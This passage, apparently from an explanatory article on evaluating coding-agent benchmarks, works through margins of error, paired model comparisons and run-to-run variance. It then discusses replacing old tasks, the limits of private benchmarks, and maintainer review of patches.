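or 4.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, so a score of 58% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 66%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks, or 528. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't include errors in the tests or the effect of leaving out whole kinds of work.

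The margin of error for the difference between two models is larger, at about 12 points, if each model gets its own random set of tasks. A paired comparison gives both models the same tasks, so neither gets an easier set. The difference then depends only on the tasks that only one of them solves.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen and the variation in a model's answers to the same task. Averaging over several runs reduces only the second kind. After a hundred runs, a team would know precisely how a model does on these 132 tasks but would still be unsure how it would do on another 132.

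Liu and Han's results on the 45 hard tasks give a rough idea of the sizes involved. If a model has a chance q of solving a task, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single run. A disagreement rate of 13% therefore means that variation between runs contributes 0.065 of the total variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. Three runs cut that part to a third. For a paired comparison, the total variance is about 0.26, the share of tasks on which two models disagree, and variation between runs makes up half of it. For 132 tasks, this gives the following 95% margins:

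| What the team wants to know | One run | Average of three runs | Average of very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's solve rate | ±8.4 points | ±7.6 points | ±7.2 points |
| Difference between two models on separate sets of tasks | ±11.9 points | ±10.8 points | ±10.2 points |
| Difference between two models on the same tasks | ±8.7 points | ±7.1 points | ±6.2 points |

Repeated runs help more when comparing models than when forecasting a success rate, and they can help even more if the models tend to solve the same tasks. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that comparing the models task by task and averaging repeated runs together reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

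Chance could explain a 5-point gap between models on Harvest, but not the 15-point gap between the best and worst. Detecting a 5-point gap takes several hundred tasks. Shahidi and colleagues used about 550 tasks and paired comparisons, and found that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.9.

### Replacing old tasks

Jha and colleagues regularly replace REAP's tasks with newer ones. This limits contamination and keeps the code runnable with current tools. Tests also need rechecking, because a change elsewhere in the repository can make a stable test fail.

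Replacing tasks makes it harder to measure progress. The best model solved 72.2% of the tasks in the first version of Meta's benchmark and 58.2% of those in Harvest, but the tasks were different, so the lower score doesn't mean models got worse. To compare two models, a team should run both on the same version. To follow progress over several years, it can keep some old tasks in each new version or rerun an older model on the new tasks, though old models and tools may not stay available for long.

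### Private tasks and human review

Neither Meta benchmark is public, because the tasks contain the company's code. The solutions are therefore unlikely to be in public models' training data, but outsiders can't check the tasks for unfair tests or leaked answers. OpenAI and Dan et al. could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. Dan et al. have also released their repaired tasks. Their network restrictions stop agents from looking up the solutions, but a model may still reproduce a solution that was in its training data.

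A company can make a private benchmark easier to trust by publishing how many commits it discarded at each step and how the reference and empty patches scored. It could also let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample of tasks. Even together, these measures would give outsiders less evidence than publishing the tasks.

After its audit, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Such tasks can have clearer requests and fairer tests than those taken from old pull requests, but they are not a sample of work that a team actually did. They also take a long time to write. FrontierCode spent 40 hours on each task, and at that rate 132 tasks would take 5,280 hours, or close to three years of full-time work for one person.

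Having maintainers review the patches comes closest to a real merge decision, but reviewers disagree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. A team could run tests on every patch and have maintainers review a random sample of those that pass. At least two people should review each sampled patch, so the team can tell how much of the difference between two agents' results comes from who reviewed their patches. Shahidi and colleagues had only one engineer rate each task, so they couldn't measure how often their reviewers would have disagreed.
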